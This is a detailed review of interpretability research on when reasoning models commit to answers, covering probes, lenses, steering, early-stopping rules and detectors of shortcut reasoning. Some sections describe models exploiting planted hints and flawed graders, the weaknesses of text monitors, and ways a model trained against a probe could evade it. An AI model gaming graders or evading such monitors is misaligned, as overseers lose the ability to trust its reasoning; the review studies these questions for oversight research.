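*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial chain: a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the option that the reasoning seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A". The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder GPQA Diamond.

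Their probe combines the activations from every token up to the cut. It learns which positions to weight most heavily (through q) and how to turn activations into answer scores (through V):

scores = Σ_t w_t V h_t, where w_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

The researchers trained one such "attention probe" per layer on MMLU-Redux chains cut at random points. Averaged over positions in the chain, the best probe for R1 predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time on new questions. A linear probe given one token at a time was right 31.9% of the time, barely above chance (about 28%). The researchers conclude that the model does not keep its answer in every token's activations. But the linear probe used the same weights at every position, so a linear probe might still find the answer at particular tokens.

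As a control, they trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out information and does no extra computation. But no probe could predict random labels on new questions, however much computation it did. The control can catch errors in the test procedure, but it doesn't show how much computation the probe does.

To summarize the comparison with the monitor, the researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and took the difference between the slopes:

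| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes are per full chain, 0.417 means the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe from start to finish. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning and the monitor caught up later. The researchers call this reasoning performative. On GPQA Diamond, R1's probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, which they interpret as genuine reasoning.

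The two methods can differ in accuracy even when the slope gap is near zero. If a probe rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the monitor rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the gap is zero, although the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on GPQA Diamond is about half its gap on MMLU-Redux. Its probe transferred poorly to GPQA, where it was right 50.7% of the time, but the forced answers, which needed no training, show a similar pattern.

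The monitor also faced a stricter test. The probe always had to pick an option, so it would score about 25% even by guessing. The monitor was told not to solve the question and to abstain unless the text showed a clear direction. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a monitor that solved the easy ones would often have named R1's answer immediately, with no evidence from the text. The gap therefore shows that R1 expresses a preference late in its text. A person who talked through four options before naming one would produce the same gap, whether or not talking through them affected the choice. A fairer test would force the monitor to choose, or let the probe abstain when its confidence is low.

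The comparison between the probe and the forced answer matters more for tracking commitment. When the two disagreed early in R1's chain of thought, the forced answer matched the final answer more often on MMLU-Redux and slightly more often on GPQA Diamond. On average, probing R1's activations did not reveal its final answer earlier than forcing it to answer. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, the probe matched the final answer more often when the two disagreed.

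Probing the activations helped most for the models distilled from R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe clearly outperformed forced answers throughout the chain. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the two performed similarly at first, but the forced answers became less accurate in the second half. The researchers suggest that a forced answer may draw too heavily on what the model is working out at that moment, which would fit the intermediate values that Wang and Zhu saw. A probe is a useful check on such a drop, though some of its advantage may come from training, which can teach it to correct for a model's preference for certain letters. Forced answers have no such correction.

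### Backtracking and the probe's confidence

The same researchers had Gemini mark every step at which a model backtracked, announced a realization or reconsidered an earlier point, to test whether these steps coincide with real changes inside the model. They labeled a chain "high confidence" if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 chains qualified.

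*Reasoning Theater* states in its abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's reading. The detailed results show a much smaller difference. R1 made 2.0 turns per 100 steps in high-confidence chains, where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. Turns are thus about half as common in high-confidence chains, so a reader can't infer from one that the model's preference was in doubt.

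Within a chain, turns did not consistently follow changes in the leading option's probability. The researchers checked whether a turn came within ten steps after a 20-point change. In R1's MMLU-Redux chains, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change. They found no such pattern on GPQA Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b the turns seemed to come before the changes. These results varied substantially with the window length and threshold. The researchers conclude that no simple local rule links turns to probability changes, which agrees with the results for "wait" and "but" in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

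### When the lens finds an answer and when the text states it

Li and colleagues used the logit lens to compare when a model commits to an answer internally with when it writes that answer. At the end of each step, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They counted the answer as written if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Across nine open models and seven question sets, the two measures agreed at an average of 61.9% of steps.

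A lens that isn't working can still agree with the text at most steps, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how often the activations contain an answer the model hasn't written yet. Suppose a chain of thought has ten steps and states the answer only in the last. A lens that finds the answer from the first step onward agrees with the text only at the last step, while one that never finds it agrees at the other nine.

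The answer can appear first in either the text or the lens. On MMLU-Pro, it tended to appear in the text first. Li and colleagues interpret most mismatches as text that continues after the model has settled on an answer. Yet they estimate that 85% of the flat steps they call confabulated came from chains in which the lens did not lead the text by two or more steps.

They also track the correct answer, even in chains that end in a different one. In the 35 combinations of model and question set for which they report accuracy with and without a chain, the models were right 68.6% of the time with a chain. So in roughly three chains out of ten, the lens tracked an answer that the model did not give. Suppose a model settles on B at once, the correct answer is C, and the text contains a long argument for B and no mention of C. The lens gives C a low probability and C never appears in the text, so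 every step counts as agreement, even though the model committed to B long before its text showed this.

The researchers checked the logit lens against two related methods. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe the activation's content. It agreed with the logit lens at about 75% of 8,864 steps, and in nearly all the other cases it found the correct answer where the logit lens did not. Li and colleagues therefore call the logit lens conservative. This supports trusting the lens when it finds the answer, but because it misses the answer at about a quarter of steps, it may date many commitments too late. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix, agreed with the logit lens at 99% of steps or more in four tests, but the two methods are so closely related that they probably make some of the same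 errors.

### Arithmetic with a known number of calculations

In general question sets, nobody knows how many internal operations a model needs to reach an answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) controlled this number in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* by using small arithmetic problems with only single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". In this example, the models wrote out the equations and found B = 5, then A = 6. They got nearly every problem right.

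The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, on 10,000 problems each. They tested it on 2,000 problems that shared no equations with the training set. These are the highest accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out a value that the answer did not depend on:

| Calculations needed to find the value | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
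| One | 36–51% | 100% |
| Two | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| Three | 18% | 100% |

Nine models gave similar results on two-step problems like the one above. Before the chain of thought began, probes correctly predicted B, which takes one addition, in 29% to 67% of problems, and A in 18% to 26%. The figure for A was exactly 17.8% for five of the models, which suggests that their probes had learned only to guess the most common digit.

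Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe's accuracy exceeds 90%, and conclude that models work out their answers while they write. The evidence for this is strong when an answer takes two or more calculations, but for a single addition the conclusion depends on the threshold. For Qwen2.5-32B, a probe correctly predicted B in 67% of problems before the chain began, so the activations already contained a good deal of information about the sum, even if the model didn't yet hold it reliably.

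These results also show that a simple probe has limited ability to predict an answer the model has not computed. The models solved nearly all the problems, so the final answer was almost perfectly predictable from the question. An ideal probe would have found it before the chain of thought began, but the linear probes could not. When a linear probe does find a multi-step answer early, this is therefore stronger evidence that the model has computed it than the general argument about predictability would suggest. The attention probe in *Reasoning Theater* combines information from many positions and may be able to do more of the computation itself.

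During the chain, the probe for B passed 90% about one token before the model wrote B's value. The model was about to write the digit, so the ordinary next-token probability would have shown it too.

The researchers then used activation patching to test which activations the answer depends on. They copied some activations from a run on one problem into a run on another and checked whether the output changed to the first problem's answer. Each time, they replaced the activations of one equation in four neighboring layers and held the written chain fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the chain often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the equation "B = 2 + 3" in the chain, but hardly on the same equation in the question.

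Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is faithful to the final answer. Because they held the text fixed, the model already had "A = 1 + 5" in its context when it gave the result and did not need to return to the question. The experiment shows that the model uses such text when it is present, but it does not test whether the question had already influenced the text's content, which they explicitly leave out of their study.

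### Looking for answers in the question's own tokens

A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so if a lens finds the answer in the activations at the question's tokens, the chain of thought can't have put it there. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) searched for such answers in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. They used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens first multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how a small change in them usually affects the last layer. It is meant to detect both what the model is about to write and content that it passes on to later tokens.

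They asked 400 questions, told the model to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first among all words at any token and in any layer before the reasoning began. For comparison, they did the same with a plausible wrong answer of the same kind:

| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
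| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The wrong-answer control is important because the test is easy to pass. In a model with 34 layers, a 40-token prompt has 1,360 combinations of token and layer, and a word passes if it ranks first at any one of them. Wrong answers rarely passed, except on the ordering puzzles, so the lenses were detecting more than the kind of word the question called for.

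The pattern agrees with the arithmetic results. Facts are usually readable in the question, while the order of several objects becomes readable only as the model writes. But for more than half of the two-fact questions, neither lens showed the answer in advance. The researchers tested one small model, and only on questions it got right.

They did not change any activations in this test, so they make no claim that the model used the answers they found. Another of their experiments shows why finding an answer in the activations doesn't establish that the model uses it there. The model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with no written reasoning. Using the J-lens, the researchers found "Texas" at the token "Dallas" and again, in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. They then replaced the part of the activations that the lens linked to one state with the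 corresponding part for another, such as California for Texas. When they did this at the city's token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 U.S. cases. When they did it at the last token, the model gave the new capital in at most 8%, although the state was just as readable there.

### Pushing the activations toward another answer

The state swap is a form of steering, in which researchers change activations to see whether the output changes accordingly. Cox and colleagues tried steering on whole chains of thought, using five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, ordering three objects, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

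Their probes use the difference between averages described above, measured at the colon just before the reasoning. They report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" chain above a random "no" chain, where guessing gives 0.5. They also edited the text, either replacing the chain with an ellipsis or substituting a similar chain that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

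| Task | Probe AUC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Ordering objects | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgments | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the chain of thought began, and the models rarely needed the chain to reach that answer. Yet a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers in every model. An answer can therefore be predictable before the chain and still depend on the chain's content.

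On the ordering puzzles, removing the chain changed none of the 50 answers tested for two of the Qwen2.5 models, but the probes reached an AUC of only about 0.7. Forcing an answer may have revealed information that the probe missed. Alternatively, these models may have had a default answer. The researchers tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, and a model that nearly always answers "yes" would keep its answer on most of those.

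For the steering experiment, the researchers took the probe's direction w and added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new h = h + α w

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They tried strengths up to 20 in the layer where the probe worked best, on questions the model had answered correctly. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at right angles to w.

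Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in a random direction for every model and task. The researchers plot flip rates against strength without giving a single number per model. Flip rates for random pushes leveled off at around 50%, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. The difference between the two kinds of push was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because random pushes changed fewer of these models' answers.

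The control used 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. Those it got wrong may have been closer calls and easier to flip, which would understate the advantage of w. Strong pushes could bias the comparison the other way, because they often left the model unable to give a usable answer. The researchers dropped any setting with fewer than 20 usable answers, so the curves describe only the outputs that remained.

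They also examined the reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer about a sports sentence. In others, it stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. The researchers argue that in the first kind of case the model's reasoning is intact but supports a different answer, while in the second the answer changes without support from the written reasoning.

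Steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it, since many flipped chains had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. GPT-5-mini classified the flipped chains, and in a sample of 200 that the researchers used to check its consistency, it put 108 in this category. Another 47 had false premises that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises with the wrong conclusion. A second run gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

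A larger problem for questions of timing is that Cox and colleagues kept pushing the activations while the model wrote its answer. A constant push toward "no" could change the final word directly, even if the model's preference before the chain of thought had no lasting influence. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer phrase. They also found that the directions correspond to general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, so adding w may change how the model judges the statement at each step rather than edit an answer stored at the start.

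Steering changed few answers on any task in gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model the researchers tried, and had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on their written text, but add that their form of steering may be too weak for such a model.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, the researchers could estimate the model's preference from its activations but could hardly change it by steering. The models, tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with Cox and colleagues, but both cases show that a direction can predict an answer well and still be poor for changing it.

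Li and colleagues intervened in a different way, by reducing the part of the activations that corresponds to the correct answer's token. With d as that token's direction, scaled to length 1, they computed:

new h = h − α (h · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d. Setting α = 10 reverses the component and makes it nine times as large, which pushes strongly against the answer. They tested strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most.

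The largest effect came from the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on ProsQA, a planning task with invented words. Its answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse on 55% of 20 questions. Across the three question sets tested, an average of 12% to 17% of answers changed this way, depending on the model, and at most 10% did on GPQA Diamond. In some of the examples, the model repeated fragments of the answer or lost the end of a word, writing "wumpu" for "wumpus". The intervention clearly interfered with the model's ability to write the word, but this is weak evidence about when the model had settled on it.

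Steering can show that a change along a direction is enough to change the answer, which decoding cannot. It does not show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention, or whether the effect reaches the answer through the written text. To learn about commitment, a researcher would have to limit steering to part of the run. If steering only while the model reads the question still changes the answer after a long chain, the early preference carries through. If steering that starts after the forced-answer curve has settled also changes the answer, a settled curve does not mean the answer is fixed. Zur and colleagues' experiment on the price of a book is closest to this design, because they intervened at different points and found that steering stopped working once the model had written "loss".

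## Using the curve to stop early, find shortcuts and train models

Developers can use a probability curve to stop a chain early without knowing how the model reached its answer. They only need a good guess about whether the answer will still change. Detecting shortcuts and training on commitment points require knowing more about how the model reached it, because both treat an early answer as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

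### Stopping when the answer looks final

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe a loop that covers most early-stopping methods. Its inputs are a question, a schedule of checkpoints and a stopping rule:

1. Let the model reason until the next checkpoint.
2. Query it, usually by forcing an answer, and record the answer and its probability.
3. Apply the rule. A confidence rule stops once the answer's probability passes a threshold. An agreement rule stops once the last few forced answers match.
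4. After a stop, return the model's answer. Otherwise, discard the query and let the model continue from the same text.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which stopping when answers match can return a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B was told that two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and was asked for the older person's age in ten years, which is 109. Its forced answers after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops at two matching answers would return 99, the older person's age today, after 128 tokens. Requiring three matching answers gives 109, but only after 1,024 tokens. Counting the tokens used by the queries, that saves fewer than ten of the 1,065 tokens in the full run.

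In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 agreement rules on competition math with two models, and no rule met any of the three standards they had set in advance. The strictest standard allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point and required the rule to save at least 10% of the tokens, while the loosest allowed a fall of up to 3.5 points and required a saving of at least 30%.

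A confidence rule called DEER met all three. As *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes it, DEER forces an answer only at transitions in the reasoning, such as the word "wait", and stops if the average probability of the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold. At one threshold, it used 28.2% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.33 points. It also passed on held-out problems and on two other models.

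Mo and colleagues then varied the rule and the checkpoints separately. The table gives the largest saving that cost at most one point of accuracy:

| Rule | Checkpoints | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, ignoring queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Their own schedules | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Agreement | Transitions | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Confidence | Their own schedules | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| Confidence | Transitions | 28.3% | 30.4% |

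Confidence worked better at both sets of checkpoints, and frequent queries used up part of the saving. Suppose a rule stops a 10,000-token chain at token 6,000 after forcing a 32-token answer every 64 tokens. It avoids 4,000 tokens of reasoning but generates 2,976 tokens across 93 queries, so it saves about 10% instead of 40%.

Forced answers from one chain follow mostly the same reasoning text, so they can repeat the same mistake. They also depend on the wording of the suffix. In the first tenth of a chain, two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. A rule that required twelve matching answers before stopping saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops gave an answer that the full chain later abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the early answer was wrong and the full chain ended correctly, while the reverse happened in 16.

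Stopping at high confidence isn't always safe either. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that the first forced answer with confidence above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, averaged over 25 combinations of model and question set. The first run of three matching answers was wrong 64% of the time. These figures include questions that the model would also have answered wrongly after full reasoning, and the researchers checked every step instead of only transitions, so the results are compatible with DEER's small loss of accuracy in the other study.

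DEER did worse in Nguyen and colleagues' audit of ten methods, which used other models and a wider range of questions. On math and science, DEER lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.2% to 68.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. On two sets of questions that test factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored lower when DEER stopped its reasoning early (46.5%) than with no reasoning (52.4%) or full reasoning (56.9%). *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes asking the model whether it has reasoned enough. A variant of that method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's math and science accuracy to 52.9%.

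Most methods in the audit failed mainly because they stopped before the model had a reliable answer. This fits Wang and Zhu's finding that early forced answers are often wrong even when the model would reach the right answer if it continued.

For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found the shortest of twelve reasoning lengths that gave a correct answer to each question. Stopping there would have given gpt-oss-20b 89.4% accuracy in math and science, higher than with full reasoning. But this method uses the answer key and gives the model up to twelve chances to guess right, so it overstates what a real stopping rule could achieve.

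A simpler alternative is to cut off every chain at the same length. Dong and colleagues compared this with a small classifier trained on features of the forced answers. They limited how many questions either method could lose, counting a question as lost if the model answered it correctly after full reasoning but wrongly after an early stop. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the classifier saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed cutoff saved 20.5%.

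The averages combine tasks with very different results. On free-form math with Qwen3 models, the classifier's token savings were 10 to 17 percentage points higher than the fixed length's, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the fixed length usually saved more. Rules tuned on one task and used on another lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 task pairs, and retuning on the new task fixed this.

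Stopping rules based on probes have produced similar savings. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopping with a probe preserved 98% of full accuracy on MATH-500 with 26% fewer tokens. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question but lost roughly two points of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* also uses its probe's confidence as a stopping signal. Other papers develop the decision rule itself. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds the option to give up on a question that looks unsolvable, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats stopping as detecting a change in entropy, with a provable limit on false alarms.

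### What unchanged accuracy means

If a rule removes 30% of the reasoning and every answer stays correct, the model did not need the removed text to answer those problems. It may still have used that text, for example to check its work. If rechecking catches an error in one problem out of 200, there is a 61% chance that removing it would change no answers in a test of 100 problems, even though it would eventually cause a wrong answer.

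An unchanged average is even weaker evidence, because gains and losses can cancel out. Further reasoning sometimes spoils a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues' audit found the highest rate for R1-Qwen3-8B on a set of factual questions, where about 21% of the forced answers that came after a correct one were wrong. A stopping rule could therefore prevent many useful corrections and still leave accuracy unchanged, because it would also prevent harmful changes.

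The later text can also help readers of the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model rate how well the retained reasoning supported each answer. Among correct answers, chains that stopped early scored lower on average than full chains in 63 of 64 comparisons. A model stopped early may also keep reasoning in its reply. Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's replies after early stops contained words such as "wait" or other signs of continued reasoning.

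### High confidence as a sign of a shortcut

A model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need to work it out, so its forced-answer probability may be high from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector called ConfLens on this idea. It takes a finished chain and access to the model's token probabilities. It forces an answer after every step and computes the negative entropy of the next token:

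c_i = Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v)

This value is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and negative otherwise. ConfLens flags the chain if the area under the resulting curve exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose on separate data.

The researchers tested three kinds of shortcut on math and code questions. The open hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favored the correct answer. The hidden hint placed the correct answer in the prompt without comment, for example as the question's number, and the researchers trained the model with rewards until it learned to exploit the hint. The flawed grader, also used in training, accepted any multiple of 5 on math questions and any answer containing a 2 on code questions. The researchers labeled a chain of thought a shortcut if its answer passed only when the hint or flaw was present.

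The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The text monitor was GPT-4o reading the chain. TRACE samples eight answers at each cut and checks how early they pass the grader.

| Shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, open hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
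| Math, hidden hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Math, flawed grader | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, open hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, flawed grader | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

ConfLens did about as well as TRACE on math and took 0.35 seconds per question instead of 3.8. Both did much worse on open hints. If half of the chains were shortcuts, flagging every chain would give an F1 of 0.67, so scores near 0.63 are poor. ConfLens's AUROC on open hints in math was 0.78, which means it ranked a random shortcut below a random honest chain about 22% of the time.

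The text monitor was a weak baseline. Its prompt template includes the model's response but not the question, so GPT-4o apparently could not see the hint. A monitor that was also given the question might do better.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the correct answer's likelihood. This gave an AUROC of 0.95 for hidden hints in math but 0.10 for the flawed grader, because a model that exploits the grader often works toward a wrong answer. Asking the model for its confidence also usually failed. The researchers suggest it deliberately underreports its confidence when it takes a shortcut. But by definition, the hinted shortcut chains come from questions the model got wrong without the hint, so its low stated confidence may be accurate.

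Some shortcuts may not appear early in the curve. In one example, the model had to find a constant term and correctly derived it as 1 + 15. It then answered 15 instead of 16, and the flawed grader accepts 15. If the model switched to 15 only at the end, a detector based on early confidence would miss the shortcut.

Shen and colleagues track the probability of the model's own final answer, so they need neither a grader nor the correct answer. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 grade-school math problems, each once without a hint and once with a line stating the correct answer. Under their first-crossing rule, described earlier, the model committed at a median of 73% of the way through the chain without the hint and 3% with it. The best cutoff for telling the two groups apart misclassified 11 of the 100 chains, but they chose it on those same chains. They had expected honest reasoning to backtrack more,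 but a measure of backtracking separated the groups little better than chance.

Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt whenever they forced an answer, so a model that ignored the hint while reasoning could still copy it when told to answer immediately. The early commitment time therefore shows only that the hint made the answer available, which was true by design, not whether the reasoning relied on it.

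Easy questions also cause false alarms, because a model can settle on their answers immediately without any hint. Shen and colleagues found such questions even in their small set. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging math questions, which probably removed many of these false alarms from their results. Shortcuts may also be rare in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 chains use one, a detector that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 108 chains, 99 of them false alarms. Comparing the same question with and without a hint controls for difficulty, but the developer must already suspect that particular hint.

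### High confidence as a sign of a correct answer

Yu and colleagues use nearly the same measurement to reach the opposite verdict. Their method, STEP, treats high confidence throughout a chain as evidence that the answer is correct. It takes the final answer's share q_i of the probability after each of the n steps and computes a weighted average:

score = Σ_i w_i q_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = exp(β i / n)

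A positive β gives later steps more weight. On four multiple-choice question sets and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the score ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.92. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the score's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for counting how often the final answer was the most probable option and 0.53 for the average confidence of the words in the response.

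Later steps were more informative, and giving more weight to early steps lowered the AUROC on every question set. Performance leveled off at a β of around 5 to 10. In an eight-step chain with β = 10, the last step has 71% of the weight. The final reading alone might therefore do nearly as well as the whole curve, but Yu and colleagues do not list it as a baseline. STEP also needs a fixed list of answers that begin with different tokens.

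STEP and ConfLens can both work because they are used on different mixtures of questions. Among ordinary questions, early confidence often means the question is easy, but among hard questions with planted hints, it more often means the model used the hint.

*The Image Still Has a Say* found that the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on image questions. The researchers didn't calculate the same figure for correct answers, which may settle by the midpoint just as often, so the 33.8% can't show that early commitment predicts errors.

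The same study tested whether the image still affected the options after the model had settled. The researchers replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated image and measured how much each option's probability changed:

lift = P(option | real image) − average P(option | replacement image)

Between the start and end of the reasoning, the correct option's lift rose from 0.036 to 0.074, while the wrong option's fell from 0.026 to 0.015. The image supported the correct option more strongly, but the text had made the wrong option more probable than the correct one.

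The researchers then kept the reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. This raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the question set, and made 1% to 3% of the correct ones wrong. So some answers could still change after the chain was complete. The method treats every chain the same way and doesn't use the commitment time to choose which answers to correct.

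### Training models to stop after committing

*Drop the Act* uses commitment points to change how a model reasons. Its inputs are a base model, a set of training problems and a way to check answers:

1. In the base model's chains, label every step after the first correct forced answer as performative.
2. Train a probe to predict these labels from the base model's activations, then freeze both the probe and a copy of the base model.
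3. Train the model with reinforcement learning, sampling eight chains per problem and rewarding correct answers.
4. Run each chain's text through the frozen copy. If the probe's average score reaches a threshold, set the reward to zero and exclude the chain from the update.

The researchers compared this with the same training without the filter. A chain counts as flagged in the table if the frozen probe scored it 0.9 or higher:

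| Test | Flagged chains | Accuracy | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| Programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 12,382 → 11,875 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 |

On a fourth test, which involved using software tools, the average share of flagged blocks in a chain fell from 53% to 47%, and chains became 18% shorter. Accuracy rose from 53% to 56%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 68.

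The researchers report reductions ranging from 11% to 100%. The 100% figure comes from math, where the number of flagged chains fell from 3 to 0 out of 500. The programming result is much stronger evidence, because flagged chains fell from about 35 to 10 out of 131. Penalizing length made the programming chains even shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so shortening alone does not explain the effect.

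The study's claim that accuracy held up or improved on programming depends on how the researchers measured it. The highest accuracy they recorded during training, with randomly sampled answers, rose from 30% to 37%. In the final test, where the model always chose its most probable token, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3% (from 28 correct programs to 24). A difference of four programs could be due to chance, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

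They also report that programming chains with high probe scores were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for chains with low scores, and they interpret the extra text as a display of confidence. The labels may explain much of this gap. Only a chain that has produced a correct forced answer can contain steps labeled performative, so the probe learned to give high scores to text that follows a correct forced answer. The filter may also discourage useful checking after that point.

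Training against a measure can improve the score without changing the behavior the measure was meant to detect. A model could lower its score here in three ways. It could stop writing once it has the answer, which is what the researchers want. It could keep its early answer but arrange the text so that a forced answer becomes correct only near the end. Or it could write in a style the probe fails to recognize.

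The frozen copy offers some protection, since the model can affect the score only through the text, not by changing its own activations. But the probe then measures how the base model responds to that text, so it might not show whether the trained model has learned to settle on answers earlier.

The researchers checked for this in several ways. A new probe trained on the updated model gave similar results, with the flagged share falling from 29.0% to 6.9%. GPT-4.1, which saw neither the probe scores nor the labels, judged 49% of programming chains faithful without the filter and 73% with it. A judge comparing chains in pairs found the unfiltered one more padded in 71% of the math pairs but only 57% of the programming pairs (50% would mean no difference). Fresh forced answers on programming chains agreed perfectly with the original probe's ranking, before and after training. The probe's AUROC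 on held-out data was only 0.93, so this check may have used clearer cases.

These checks support the conclusion that the trained model writes less padding, but they do not test whether its answers depend more on the remaining text. If a model gets an answer directly from the question and then writes ten unnecessary sentences, training it to write two shortens the chain, but the answer may still come directly from the question. To test this, the researchers would have to alter the reasoning before the commitment point in both the original and the trained model and compare how often the answer changes to match.
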